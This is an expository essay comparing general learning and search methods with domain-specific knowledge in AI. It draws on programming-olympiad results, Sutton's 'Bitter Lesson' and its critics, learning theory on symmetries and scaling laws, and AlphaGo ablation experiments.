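# General Methods and Domain-Specific Techniques as Routes to Progress on Unsolved AI Problems

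## What the two routes are and where knowledge enters an AI system

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have two broad ways to make progress on a problem that machines cannot yet solve. One is to give more computation to a general method, which is a learning or search procedure that works on many problems with little change. The other is to focus on the single problem, either by building in what people know about it or by applying an existing technique that nobody has properly tried on it. The choice affects how much computation a solution needs and how much of the work carries over to the next problem. Researchers have argued about it almost since the field began.

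OpenAI tried both routes on the same six problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students who write programs that must pass hidden tests, with partial credit for solving subtasks. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company trained its general reasoning model, o1, further on programming and added a hand-designed procedure for generating and selecting programs. The resulting system, o1-ioi, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It ran them on test inputs that the model had written, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, and ranked the groups by a formula whose weights the engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 candidates at random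 would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points.

Afterwards OpenAI ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems without any olympiad-specific procedure. The model received each problem whole and produced about 1,000 candidates, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow, simple program for the same task and comparing the answers with those of its fast one. This check partly replaced the hand-designed filter. However, OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computation than o1 and on fresher data. Because the model improved at the same time as the procedure was simplified, the results don't show how much the old procedure would have added to o3.

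A year later OpenAI trained no special model for the contest, and its general-purpose models finished ahead of all but five of 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). By contrast, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Nvidia researchers adapted to programming contests and ran live, as an unofficial entry, during IOI 2026. It scored 535.4, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. For the live run, the researchers enlarged the last round of candidate solutions and added a selection step much like the one from 2024. Their standard procedure, without these additions, averaged 521.7 over five later runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live result lies inside that range, so the additions may have contributed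 little. But the standard system had also learned from thousands of contest problems, so it was still specialised for programming contests, though less so than the live version.

### The terms

An unsolved AI problem is a task that no machine yet performs at the level aimed for, such as playing a game as well as human experts or finding a new mathematical proof. Domain knowledge means facts about one problem area that people build into a system. A domain-specific technique is a part of a system that works only because of the structure of one problem area. For example, the division into subtasks in o1-ioi depends on how the olympiad awards points.

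The narrow route can also use a neglected known technique, which requires hardly any new knowledge. This is a published method that could have solved a problem earlier, but that nobody had applied to it carefully or at all. The work is to match the old method to the problem and carry the attempt through. The method may itself be general, so some cases belong to both routes. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), gave an example in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said that AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind mastered the board game Go, was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, a much older backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro. He added that it was a lot of scaling up, and that AlphaGo also searched in a new way.

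Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, counted in arithmetic operations or in processor time. Training compute goes into building a model and falls due once. Inference compute falls due each time the finished model works on a problem. If a model handles *n* problems, its total bill is

total compute = training compute + *n* × (inference compute per problem).

A heavily trained model that answers quickly can therefore use less compute in total over millions of uses, but more for a single contest. Developers can also trade training compute for compute at answer time, or the reverse, as OpenAI found with o1, whose results improved with more of either. In the 2024 case, the number of candidates fell from 10,000 per subtask to about 1,000 per problem while the training grew. This doesn't mean that o3 takes less compute to run, since one candidate can involve much more reasoning than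 another. Making a model faster can also reduce its accuracy. For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues ran a compressed version of their model that scored 6.6 percentage points lower when given a single try at the 2025 problems. However, it produced 3.7 times as much output per processor, which allowed more candidates within each five-hour session. At its peak, the run used 760 Nvidia graphics processors.

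### Where people put knowledge in

Domain knowledge can enter a system at several points.

- Input features: the engineers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gave it roughly 8,000 features for judging a position, many of them from chess experts, as Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, recounts in undated notes on the subject.
- Model structure: a convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image, because its designers know that an object can appear anywhere in the frame.
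- Training data: Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 contest problems and had another language model write worked solutions for their own models to learn from.
- Rewards: in the reinforcement learning stage, a program that earned full credit on the tests brought a reward of 1 and any other program 0.
- Search rules: o1-ioi started with the hardest subtasks and discarded candidates that disagreed with the solution to an easier one.
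- Scaffold, the software, prompts and tools around a model that organise its work: Nvidia's software put earlier programs and their subtask scores into the prompt for the next round.

A system can be general at one of these points and specific at another. OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad said the company's entry in a 2025 university programming contest had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This describes the scaffold, but not how much programming the training data contained. The amount of knowledge also varies, from very little about algorithms in a reward for passing tests to a great deal in a million worked solutions.

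Ficek and colleagues measured what each stage contributed to their smaller model's score on the 2025 olympiad. The model started at 130 points. Training on worked solutions raised its score to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. Five rounds of generating, submitting and revising programs then brought it to 468, past the gold threshold of 438.3. This last stage gave the largest gain, and it uses a lot of inference compute but little programming knowledge beyond the contest's rules. However, it also used submission scores, which are not available in a single attempt. Generality is a matter of degree, and a fair comparison has to consider every point where knowledge enters the system.

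### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019) made the best-known case for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay starts from the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation, which Sutton treats as a generalised form of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Most researchers nevertheless work as if the computation available to them will stay constant. On that assumption, domain knowledge is one of the few ways left to improve a system, and it does bring quick gains. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that cannot. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they receive.

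This argument alone would show only that built-in knowledge becomes unnecessary. Sutton also argues that it does harm, mostly because of its effects on researchers. They can't spend the time they use to encode knowledge on methods that scale, and they grow attached to their approach. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a system until it can no longer make good use of more computation. Sutton concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to.

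Sutton's evidence comes from the history of four fields. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, when programs combined search with self-play (learning by playing against copies of themselves). In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, against systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later reduced the reliance on built-in knowledge further. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton sees a regular sequence in these cases: researchers build knowledge in, it helps for a while, progress levels off, and the breakthrough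 comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. He therefore advises building in only the "meta-methods" that let a machine make discoveries, and leaving out what people have already discovered.

The essay relies on four fields, a small sample that its author chose. It also gives no figures for how much compute each side used, although its central claim about the long run depends on those figures.

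### Objections, and replies open to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human effort has moved to a different part of the system rather than disappeared. People design convolutional networks to handle objects that shift position, and Brooks estimates that making a network learn this from examples would raise the cost of learning by many orders of magnitude. People also collect and label the training images, which Brooks thinks builds in knowledge just as much as programming it directly. He calls leaving this work out of the account "sleight of hand". He adds that computation is no longer getting cheaper as it used to. Some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for a single chip was moving from one year to twenty, and a self-driving car already needed about 2,500 watts for its computers, compared with 20 for a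 human brain. His lesson from the seventy years is to count the total cost of a solution, including human ingenuity and energy.

Sutton has a partial answer on network design. A convolutional layer builds in much less knowledge about vision than the hand-made detectors it replaced, and the same layer serves thousands of tasks, so little human effort goes into each one. His essay still has some tension, because it names convolution among the few notions that modern vision systems keep and later lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. The two men are closer on data than the titles of their pieces suggest, because Sutton has since come to treat human-made training data as human knowledge too, and criticises language models for relying on it.

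Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and Nielsen asks whether that means five years, twenty or a hundred. Without a timescale, the claim doesn't help a researcher choose a method for the next decade. Suppose that a general method needs *R* times as much compute as a knowledge-based one to reach the same level, and that the price of compute halves every *h* years. The general method will cost what its rival costs today after *h* × log₂*R* years. In the interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (Sequoia Capital, 2026), Sutton assumes a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, the wait is about ten years if the general method needs a hundred times as much compute, and about twenty if it needs ten thousand times as much. With the twenty-year doubling that worried Brooks, the wait for the hundredfold case would be more than 130 years. Researchers with larger budgets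 can adopt the general method sooner.

Nielsen also thinks that mixtures of general methods and domain knowledge often win. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second and also used a lot of chess knowledge. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach of learning from the rules alone would have lost to it in 1997. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems in particle physics that are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Sutton can reply, as Nielsen notes, that mixtures win for a time and are then overtaken, as Deep Blue's kind was. That reply is hard to refute because it doesn't specify when the mixture must lose. Rezende's suggestion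 is more useful because it can be used to predict where built-in knowledge should keep its value.

*Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), a chapter in a report by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), describes a pendulum swinging between general methods and specialist knowledge. In the 1960s and 1970s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, tried to build general problem solvers. In the 1980s expert systems, programs filled with hand-coded specialist knowledge, easily surpassed them. In the 2010s large data sets and faster processors brought general methods back in the form of deep learning. The success of expert systems is awkward for Sutton's account, though he can say it was one of the temporary gains he describes.

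The panel expected the field to shift again. It wrote that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end", citing the end of Moore's law, the growing size of models, the shortage of data in many fields and the brittleness of trained networks. Its example of a promising mixture was Dr. Fill, a program that won the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament by combining deep learning with older AI methods and crossword-specific knowledge. Five years later the forecast looks wrong. The panel called the growth in model size unsupportable when the record, held by the language model GPT-3, was 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The model that outscored every contestant at IOI 2026 was produced by deep learning and has 550 billion. The panel's claim that people go on choosing structures and training methods to suit the problem has held up better.

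### Whether language models count as a general method

Large language models are the most successful AI systems of recent years, and both sides could claim them. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, reports that Sutton's essay has become "a bit of biblical text" among the people who build these models. He says they ask whether any new idea will automatically benefit from added computation. They assume language models do, because of scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, data or size. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, an economist's rereading of the essay, Buchanan (2026) also counts language processing as evidence that Sutton was right.

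Sutton has reservations about the compliment. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They learn from what people have written, which is in finite supply. He expects language models to be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and observing the results, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel asked why a developer could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton had no objection in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had "always turned out to be bad" in practice, and speculated that this was because people get locked into it.

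Patel answered at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He grants that present models learn nothing while in use and depend on human data, which is hard to increase. But he regards imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous, and he compares human text to fossil fuel, which can run out but is a necessary step toward other sources. AlphaGo, which started from human games, was weaker than AlphaZero, which used none, but it was still superhuman, so the human data had not kept it below that level. He also argues that no one could have trained a model to win mathematics medals by reward alone, because without some prior skill it would almost never have earned a reward to learn from.

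An experiment by Ficek and colleagues bears on this last point. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to their smaller base model, its single-try score on the 2025 olympiad rose from 21.7 to 24.9 percent in 30 steps. When they first trained the model on the worked solutions for three passes, it scored 48.7 percent after the same number of steps, and nearly all of the gain came from the solutions. Imitation improved the model much faster at the start. This is consistent with Sutton's view that knowledge always helps in the short term, but 30 steps are too few to test the long run.

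Karpathy disputes the idea that animals learn from scratch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises his view that evolution gives them much of their ability before birth. Part of the disagreement is also about the goal, since Sutton takes the infant or the squirrel as the model of intelligence, while Patel has science and engineering in mind. Sutton treats mathematics as a separate case because its rules are known in advance, so proving a theorem is more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves.

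By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he described language models as a positive example of the bitter lesson because they allowed enormous scaling, and a negative one because the supply of human text eventually runs short. He thinks it "a big mistake" to fill the gap with synthetic, or program-generated, data. Javed's reason is that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good. Yet Sutton also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and the year before he had called the bitter lesson an observation about the past seventy years that need not hold for the next seventy. Language models are best described as general in their learning procedure but full of human knowledge in their data. When one beats a specialised program, the result is therefore evidence about hand-built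 techniques, but much weaker evidence about human knowledge in general.

### Two claims to test

Most of this dispute rests on two claims that can be checked with experiments and records. One is that a system with less knowledge built into its features, structure, data or search rules should need more compute for training, inference or both to reach the same performance. Sutton and Brooks largely agree on this but disagree about whether the extra compute is affordable. Sutton expects falling prices to make it so. The claim would fail wherever the built-in knowledge was useless or wrong, because removing it would then require no extra compute.

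The other claim is that a well-chosen piece of knowledge or a neglected known technique can solve a narrow problem with modest computing resources. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, used far fewer computing resources than the programs that had defeated people at other games, according to Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker*. Brooks's demand for a total cost applies here too. A final run that needs little computing may follow years of human work, and we can't tell from the known successes how many similarly modest attempts on other problems failed.

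## Theory: how much data and compute built-in knowledge can save

Sutton and Brooks both largely accept that a system with less built-in knowledge needs more compute. Theorists have worked out how much more for simplified learners, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of knowledge. An older objection to general methods is that no single method can be good at everything.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

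In the 1990s, David Wolpert published the first no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely and performance is measured only on unseen examples. People often cite them as a reason to design a special learner for each problem.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example in which someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings went. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule therefore has an expected error rate of one half, which is no better than guessing.

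The result depends on assuming that all histories are equally likely. Past mornings then carry no information about the next one, so the assumption itself rules out learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw the more modest conclusion that any procedure that turns data into predictions must have an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it prefer some solutions before it sees data. General methods need such assumptions too, so the useful question is how many real problems one set of assumptions can work for.

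*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single learning method can serve a great many problems, because real problems share structure. The paper measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A random string has at most about a one in 500,000 chance of being compressible by even 20 bits, whereas real data sets compress well. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. In one experiment, the researchers turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though their assumptions about images were wrong for this data, in which neighbouring pixels have no spatial relation. A mathematical bound that relies only on the simplicity of what the networks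 had learned explained nearly all of this success.

Wolpert (2020) responds to arguments of this kind in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. He explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, so showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not, on its own, establish which algorithm to use. Without an assumption about the world, even cross-validation, which picks the algorithm that does best on held-out data, has no advantage over picking the one that does worst. His logic is right, but Goldblum and colleagues support their assumption with measurements on actual data sets, and the theorems give no reason to reject such evidence. The theorems therefore don't show that a general method must fail on a particular unsolved problem.

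However, the experiment with tables shows only that a mismatched network can learn, and gives little evidence of how efficiently it does so compared with a well-matched one. Another of the paper's calculations has the same gap. If a computer chooses among 100 million candidate models by testing each on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a 99 percent probability that the winner's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Choosing automatically therefore takes little data, but somebody has to train 100 million models first, and the researchers call the procedure impractical. A person who knows which few models to try saves most of that compute.

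### What a known symmetry saves

Symmetry is one of the few kinds of knowledge whose value theorists can calculate exactly. A Go board looks the same after any quarter turn, with or without a reflection, so each position has eight equivalent versions. A symmetry constraint built into a model guarantees that it treats these versions consistently. Without the constraint, the model has to learn from examples that they are equivalent.

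Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated the saving for kernel regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. With a fixed amount of noise in the data, the error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to

(*V*/*n*)^(*s*/(*s* + *d*/2)),

where *n* is the number of examples, *s* is the smoothness of the function to be learned, and *V* and *d* are the volume and dimension of the space of inputs once equivalent inputs count as one. A finite group of symmetries divides *V* by the size of the group. With eight symmetries, 10,000 examples do the work of 80,000. Because the exponent in this setting lies between one half and one, that cuts the error by a factor of between 2.8 and 8. The two researchers also proved that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst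 case. Go positions are discrete, while the theorem covers smooth spaces, so the board is only an illustration.

Some groups are much larger. A set of ten objects has about 3.6 million orderings, so a learner that ignores order could in principle need fewer examples by that factor. However, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the saving approaches the full size of the group only as the number of examples grows. The saving is smaller when data are scarce, which is when a developer would most want it.

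Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, help more because they reduce the dimension *d*. For a cloud of ten points in space, ignoring position and orientation lowers *d* from 30 to 24. If *s* is 20, cutting the error tenfold takes about 56 times as many examples without the symmetry and 40 times as many with it. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 3,160 times as many without it and 1,580 times as many with it, so the advantage grows as the target error shrinks.

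Convolutional networks assume that an object can appear anywhere in an image (shift invariance) and that small patches carry meaning on their own (locality). Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, studied the two assumptions separately, again for kernel regression. Only locality changed the exponent. If the target has smoothness 1 on their scale and depends on patches of three values, a learner that looks at such patches needs 8 times as many examples to halve its error, while one that takes in thirty values at once needs about a billion times as many.

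Deep networks gave a different result from kernel methods. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of sequences generated from artificial grammars. As the number of examples grew, error fell with an exponent twice as large for convolutional networks as for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For one of the grammars, cutting the avoidable error tenfold takes 10 times as many examples with a convolutional network and 100 times as many with a transformer. Networks with local connections but separate weights at each position eventually improved at the transformer's slower rate, so the convolutional network's advantage came from sharing weights across positions. The result probably differs from that for kernel methods because kernel methods don't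 learn intermediate features that could be reused across positions. The researchers also designed the convolutional network to match the grammar exactly, so this is close to a best case for built-in knowledge.

These savings in data often carry over to compute, because training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For a model of fixed size, an eighth of the data means an eighth of the compute. But imposing a symmetry can use up the whole saving. For example, one simple way to impose the Go symmetries is to average a network's output over all eight versions of a position, which takes eight evaluations instead of one. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) proves that for several families of symmetric networks, learning every function in the family by gradient descent,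 the standard training method, still takes work that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. This is a worst-case result, and many useful functions may be easier to learn, but it shows that building in a symmetry doesn't by itself make a hard problem computationally easy.

### Three ways knowledge can change a scaling law

A scaling law makes it possible to compare different kinds of knowledge in terms of compute. A common form is

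*L* = *E* + *A*·*C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the error and *C* the compute. *E* is a floor that no amount of compute removes, *A* sets the size of the error above the floor, and *α* determines how quickly that part falls. The numbers below are illustrations, except where they come from a named experiment.

**Lower *A*.** If knowledge reduces *A* by 10 percent and leaves *E* and *α* unchanged, the system needs 0.9^(1/*α*) times as much compute to reach the same error. With *α* = 0.05, that is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so the knowledge cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 8. This factor is the same at every level of error. When *α* is small, even a small reduction in *A* saves a lot of compute, because error falls slowly as compute grows. The eight symmetries of the Go board would give about the same saving if the whole saving in data carried over to compute.

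The factor is very sensitive to *α*, though. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) finds that the error of two families of language models falls with an exponent of about 1/6 once the floor *E* is subtracted. Fits that leave out *E* give smaller exponents because the floor makes the curve look flatter. With an exponent of 1/6, the same 10 percent reduction in *A* saves only a factor of about 1.9.

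If built-in knowledge raises the exponent *α*, the saving grows with scale. Suppose two systems perform equally at one unit of compute, and knowledge raises *α* from 0.05 to 0.06 in one of them. When the better system uses 100,000 units, the other needs 10 times as much compute to match it. When the better system uses 10 billion units, the other needs 100 times as much.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Liu and Gore argue that generic features of language models fix the exponents, so changes in data or design affect only the coefficients. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues report a counterexample in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026). They trained transformers that gain extra layers partway through training, and measured how much more compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same error. The ratio rose from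 1.30 at 10^18 operations to 1.55 at 10^20, whereas making the standard network deeper gave a constant ratio of 1.08. On a second data set, they project a ratio of 2.7 at 10^25 operations.

Those ratios correspond to an exponent only about 4 percent higher, so Liu and Gore's view could still be a good approximation. The change is also general and uses no facts about any subject, so it shows that design can affect an exponent but not that domain knowledge can. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) provides evidence about domain knowledge. In its models of atomic forces, the exponent depends on the type of network, including how fully the network encodes symmetry. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) offers a possible reason to expect this. It relates the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, and a continuous symmetry lowers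 that number.

**Higher *E*.** A wrong or overly rigid assumption can leave errors that no further training will remove. Convolutional networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which holds for most photographs but, as *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) points out, not for a QR code. Learned weights can partly make up for a poor assumption of this sort, but not for a false symmetry. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a digit reader that treats an image and its upside-down copy as the same, and so confuses 6 with 9. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error. For example, if a false symmetry ties together two inputs with different labels, which occur 40 and 30 percent of the time, the model has to give both the same label. It is therefore wrong at least 30 percent of the time,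 whatever its size.

A specialised method whose error levels off at a higher value can still lead for a long time before a general method overtakes it. For example, if the general method's error is *C*^(−0.1) and the specialised method's is 0.1 + 0.5·*C*^(−0.1), where *C* is compute, the general method takes the lead only when *C* exceeds 5^10, or about 9.8 million.

| Compute *C* | General method | Specialised method |
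|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 10 million | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 |

At 1,000 units of compute, the general method would need about 36 times as much to match the specialised method. The curves cross at 5^10, or about 10 million, units. At 10 billion units, the general method reaches an error of 0.1, which the specialised method approaches but never reaches.

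This is the sequence Sutton describes, an early gain followed by a plateau and then defeat. Building in a correct symmetry would not produce it, because a correct symmetry leaves the floor unchanged. Sutton also complains that hand-built knowledge complicates a system, which suggests that the knowledge could lead to the same outcome by lowering *α*, so that the system gains less from each increase in compute. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten network designs and found that the best one can change with scale. Crossing curves would explain this, whether the designs differ in their floors or their exponents.

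Goldblum and colleagues recommend soft assumptions, which training can override when the data contradict them. They combined a small image network that does well on small data sets with a large one that does well on big ones, and penalised the combination for relying on the large network. The combination performed well on both small and large data sets. A soft assumption can therefore give much of the benefit when data are scarce without increasing the error that remains when data are plentiful. In this experiment, though, both networks had to run, which took extra compute.

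A raised floor is hard to detect in advance. A researcher who stopped at 100,000 units in the table would have seen the specialised method ahead at every point. Curve fitting can also hide a raised floor. Chen and colleagues estimated *E* from the standard transformer and used the same value for the other designs, so their fit could not have revealed a difference in floors. A later run with eight times the compute had slightly lower error than predicted, which makes a higher floor less likely within that range.

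### How long a head start lasts

The rule for how long falling chip prices take to close a gap in compute also works for the compute a developer can afford, which rises with budgets too and so can double faster than prices halve. If it doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months, so the catch-up time for knowledge worth a factor *K* in compute is

*t* = *T*·log₂(*K*).

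For *K* = 50, the general method needs about 5.6 doublings, which take about 4 years if *T* is an illustrative 9 months and about 11 years if it is 24 months. Even a very large advantage lasts a limited time, because squaring *K* only doubles the wait.

The formula gives the date when the general method reaches the specialised method's present level. By then the specialised method may have improved, since its developers can also buy more compute. If the built-in knowledge lowers *A*, the specialised method stays ahead by the same factor *K* indefinitely. If the knowledge raises *α*, the lead grows. The general method can overtake only if the knowledge raises the floor or lowers *α*.

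The estimate also leaves out several factors. Building knowledge in takes time, and if it takes three years, a head start of just over four years shrinks to little more than one. *K* may also differ between training and inference. Better general algorithms shorten the head start without any new hardware. But compute can't always replace data, which favors built-in knowledge. In a field with only a few hundred measurements, a method that needs eight times as many examples may never catch up, however fast chips improve.

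The size of *K* has to be measured. With *T* at 9 months, knowledge that lowers *A* by 10 percent is equivalent to a head start of 27 months if *α* is 0.05, but only about 8 months if it is 1/6. Theory can't supply the right exponent for a new problem or show whether a given piece of knowledge is correct. Finding out requires training the system with and without the knowledge at several scales. Even a well-measured curve describes average error, while solving a problem usually means crossing a threshold, such as producing a valid proof or beating an expert. Only experiments can show what level of average error corresponds to crossing that threshold.

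## Experiments that add or remove game knowledge

Games are convenient for measuring how much a piece of knowledge helps a program, because a computer can simulate them perfectly and every game ends with a clear result. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a program, train it again, and measure how much weaker it becomes or how much longer it takes to reach the same level. Perfect simulation and clear results also limit how far the findings apply to other problems. A Go program that lacks some piece of knowledge can make up for it by playing more games, which takes only more compute, so games probably understate how much knowledge helps where data are scarce.

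### How self-play with tree search works

Many of these experiments build on a method that Google DeepMind developed for Go, where a position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, along with a value that estimates who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to look ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe the training as a loop:

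1. Starting from the current position, the search follows a path of possible moves. At each step it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier paths reached through that move. *U* is a bonus equal to *c*·*P*·√*M*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of earlier paths through it, *M* is the number through all the moves available at that point, and *c* is a constant.
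2. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages of all the moves along the path.
3. After 1,600 paths, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program makes a move, favouring those that the search visited most.
4. When the game ends, the program stores each position together with the winner and the share of visits that each move received.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *v* is the network's value, *z* is the actual result (+1 or −1), *p* stands for its move probabilities and *π* for the visit shares. The improved network then guides the next games.

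The bonus makes the search try moves that look promising but have hardly been examined. Suppose *c* is 1 and 100 paths have left a position. One move has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits, so its total is about 0.57. Another has an average value of 0.45, a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits. Its total is higher, at 0.65, so the next path takes that move.

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. In the strongest version from 2017, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 percent of their games.

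### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo relied partly on people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained its network for choosing moves on 30 million positions from games that people had played online. They then improved the network through self-play and trained a second one to predict the winner. The program also judged positions with rollouts, fast games played to the end by a simple policy that recognises small patterns of stones. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

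That paper includes a small ablation of hand-made features, such as counts of the empty points next to a group of stones. The move network predicted the human expert's move 57.0 percent of the time with all of its features, and 55.7 percent with only the raw board and the recent moves. The difference is small, but the researchers found that small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger. Inside the search, the network trained on human games also worked better than the one improved by self-play, although it was the weaker player by itself. The researchers think this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

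AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games, hand-made features or rollouts. It started from random play, and after 36 hours it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to none.

| Program | Knowledge removed | Strength | Hardware while playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | none | 3,144 Elo | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | none | 3,739 Elo | 48 TPUs |
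| AlphaGo Master | none | 4,858 Elo | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | human games, hand-made features, rollouts | 5,185 Elo | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero | board symmetries | won 61% against AlphaGo Zero's three-day version | 4 TPUs |
| MuZero | the rules inside the search | slightly above AlphaZero in Go | 800 simulated paths per move for both |

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the drop from 176 GPUs to 4 TPUs, Google's own processors for neural networks, to newer hardware as well as better algorithms. The drop covers only the hardware used to play, not to train. The three-day training run generated 4.9 million games. At 0.4 seconds per move and 150 moves per game, that is about nine years of play, so if each machine played one game at a time, more than a thousand had to work in parallel.

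The 100–0 result is weak evidence that removing human knowledge made the program stronger, because the network changed too. When Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained different networks on the same games, a more modern design added over 600 Elo points. Merging the move and value networks into one added about 600 more. These gains are comparable to the full 1,446-point difference between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

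AlphaGo Master allows a fairer comparison because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike Zero, it started from human games and used hand-made features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, so a Go program could do without this knowledge and end up stronger. But the researchers removed all three kinds of knowledge at once, so the match doesn't show which of them weakened Master, or whether any of them was useful.

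They also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The experiment compares imitation with self-play, but it doesn't test whether human games make a good starting point for self-play, which is what Patel and Sutton disagree about.

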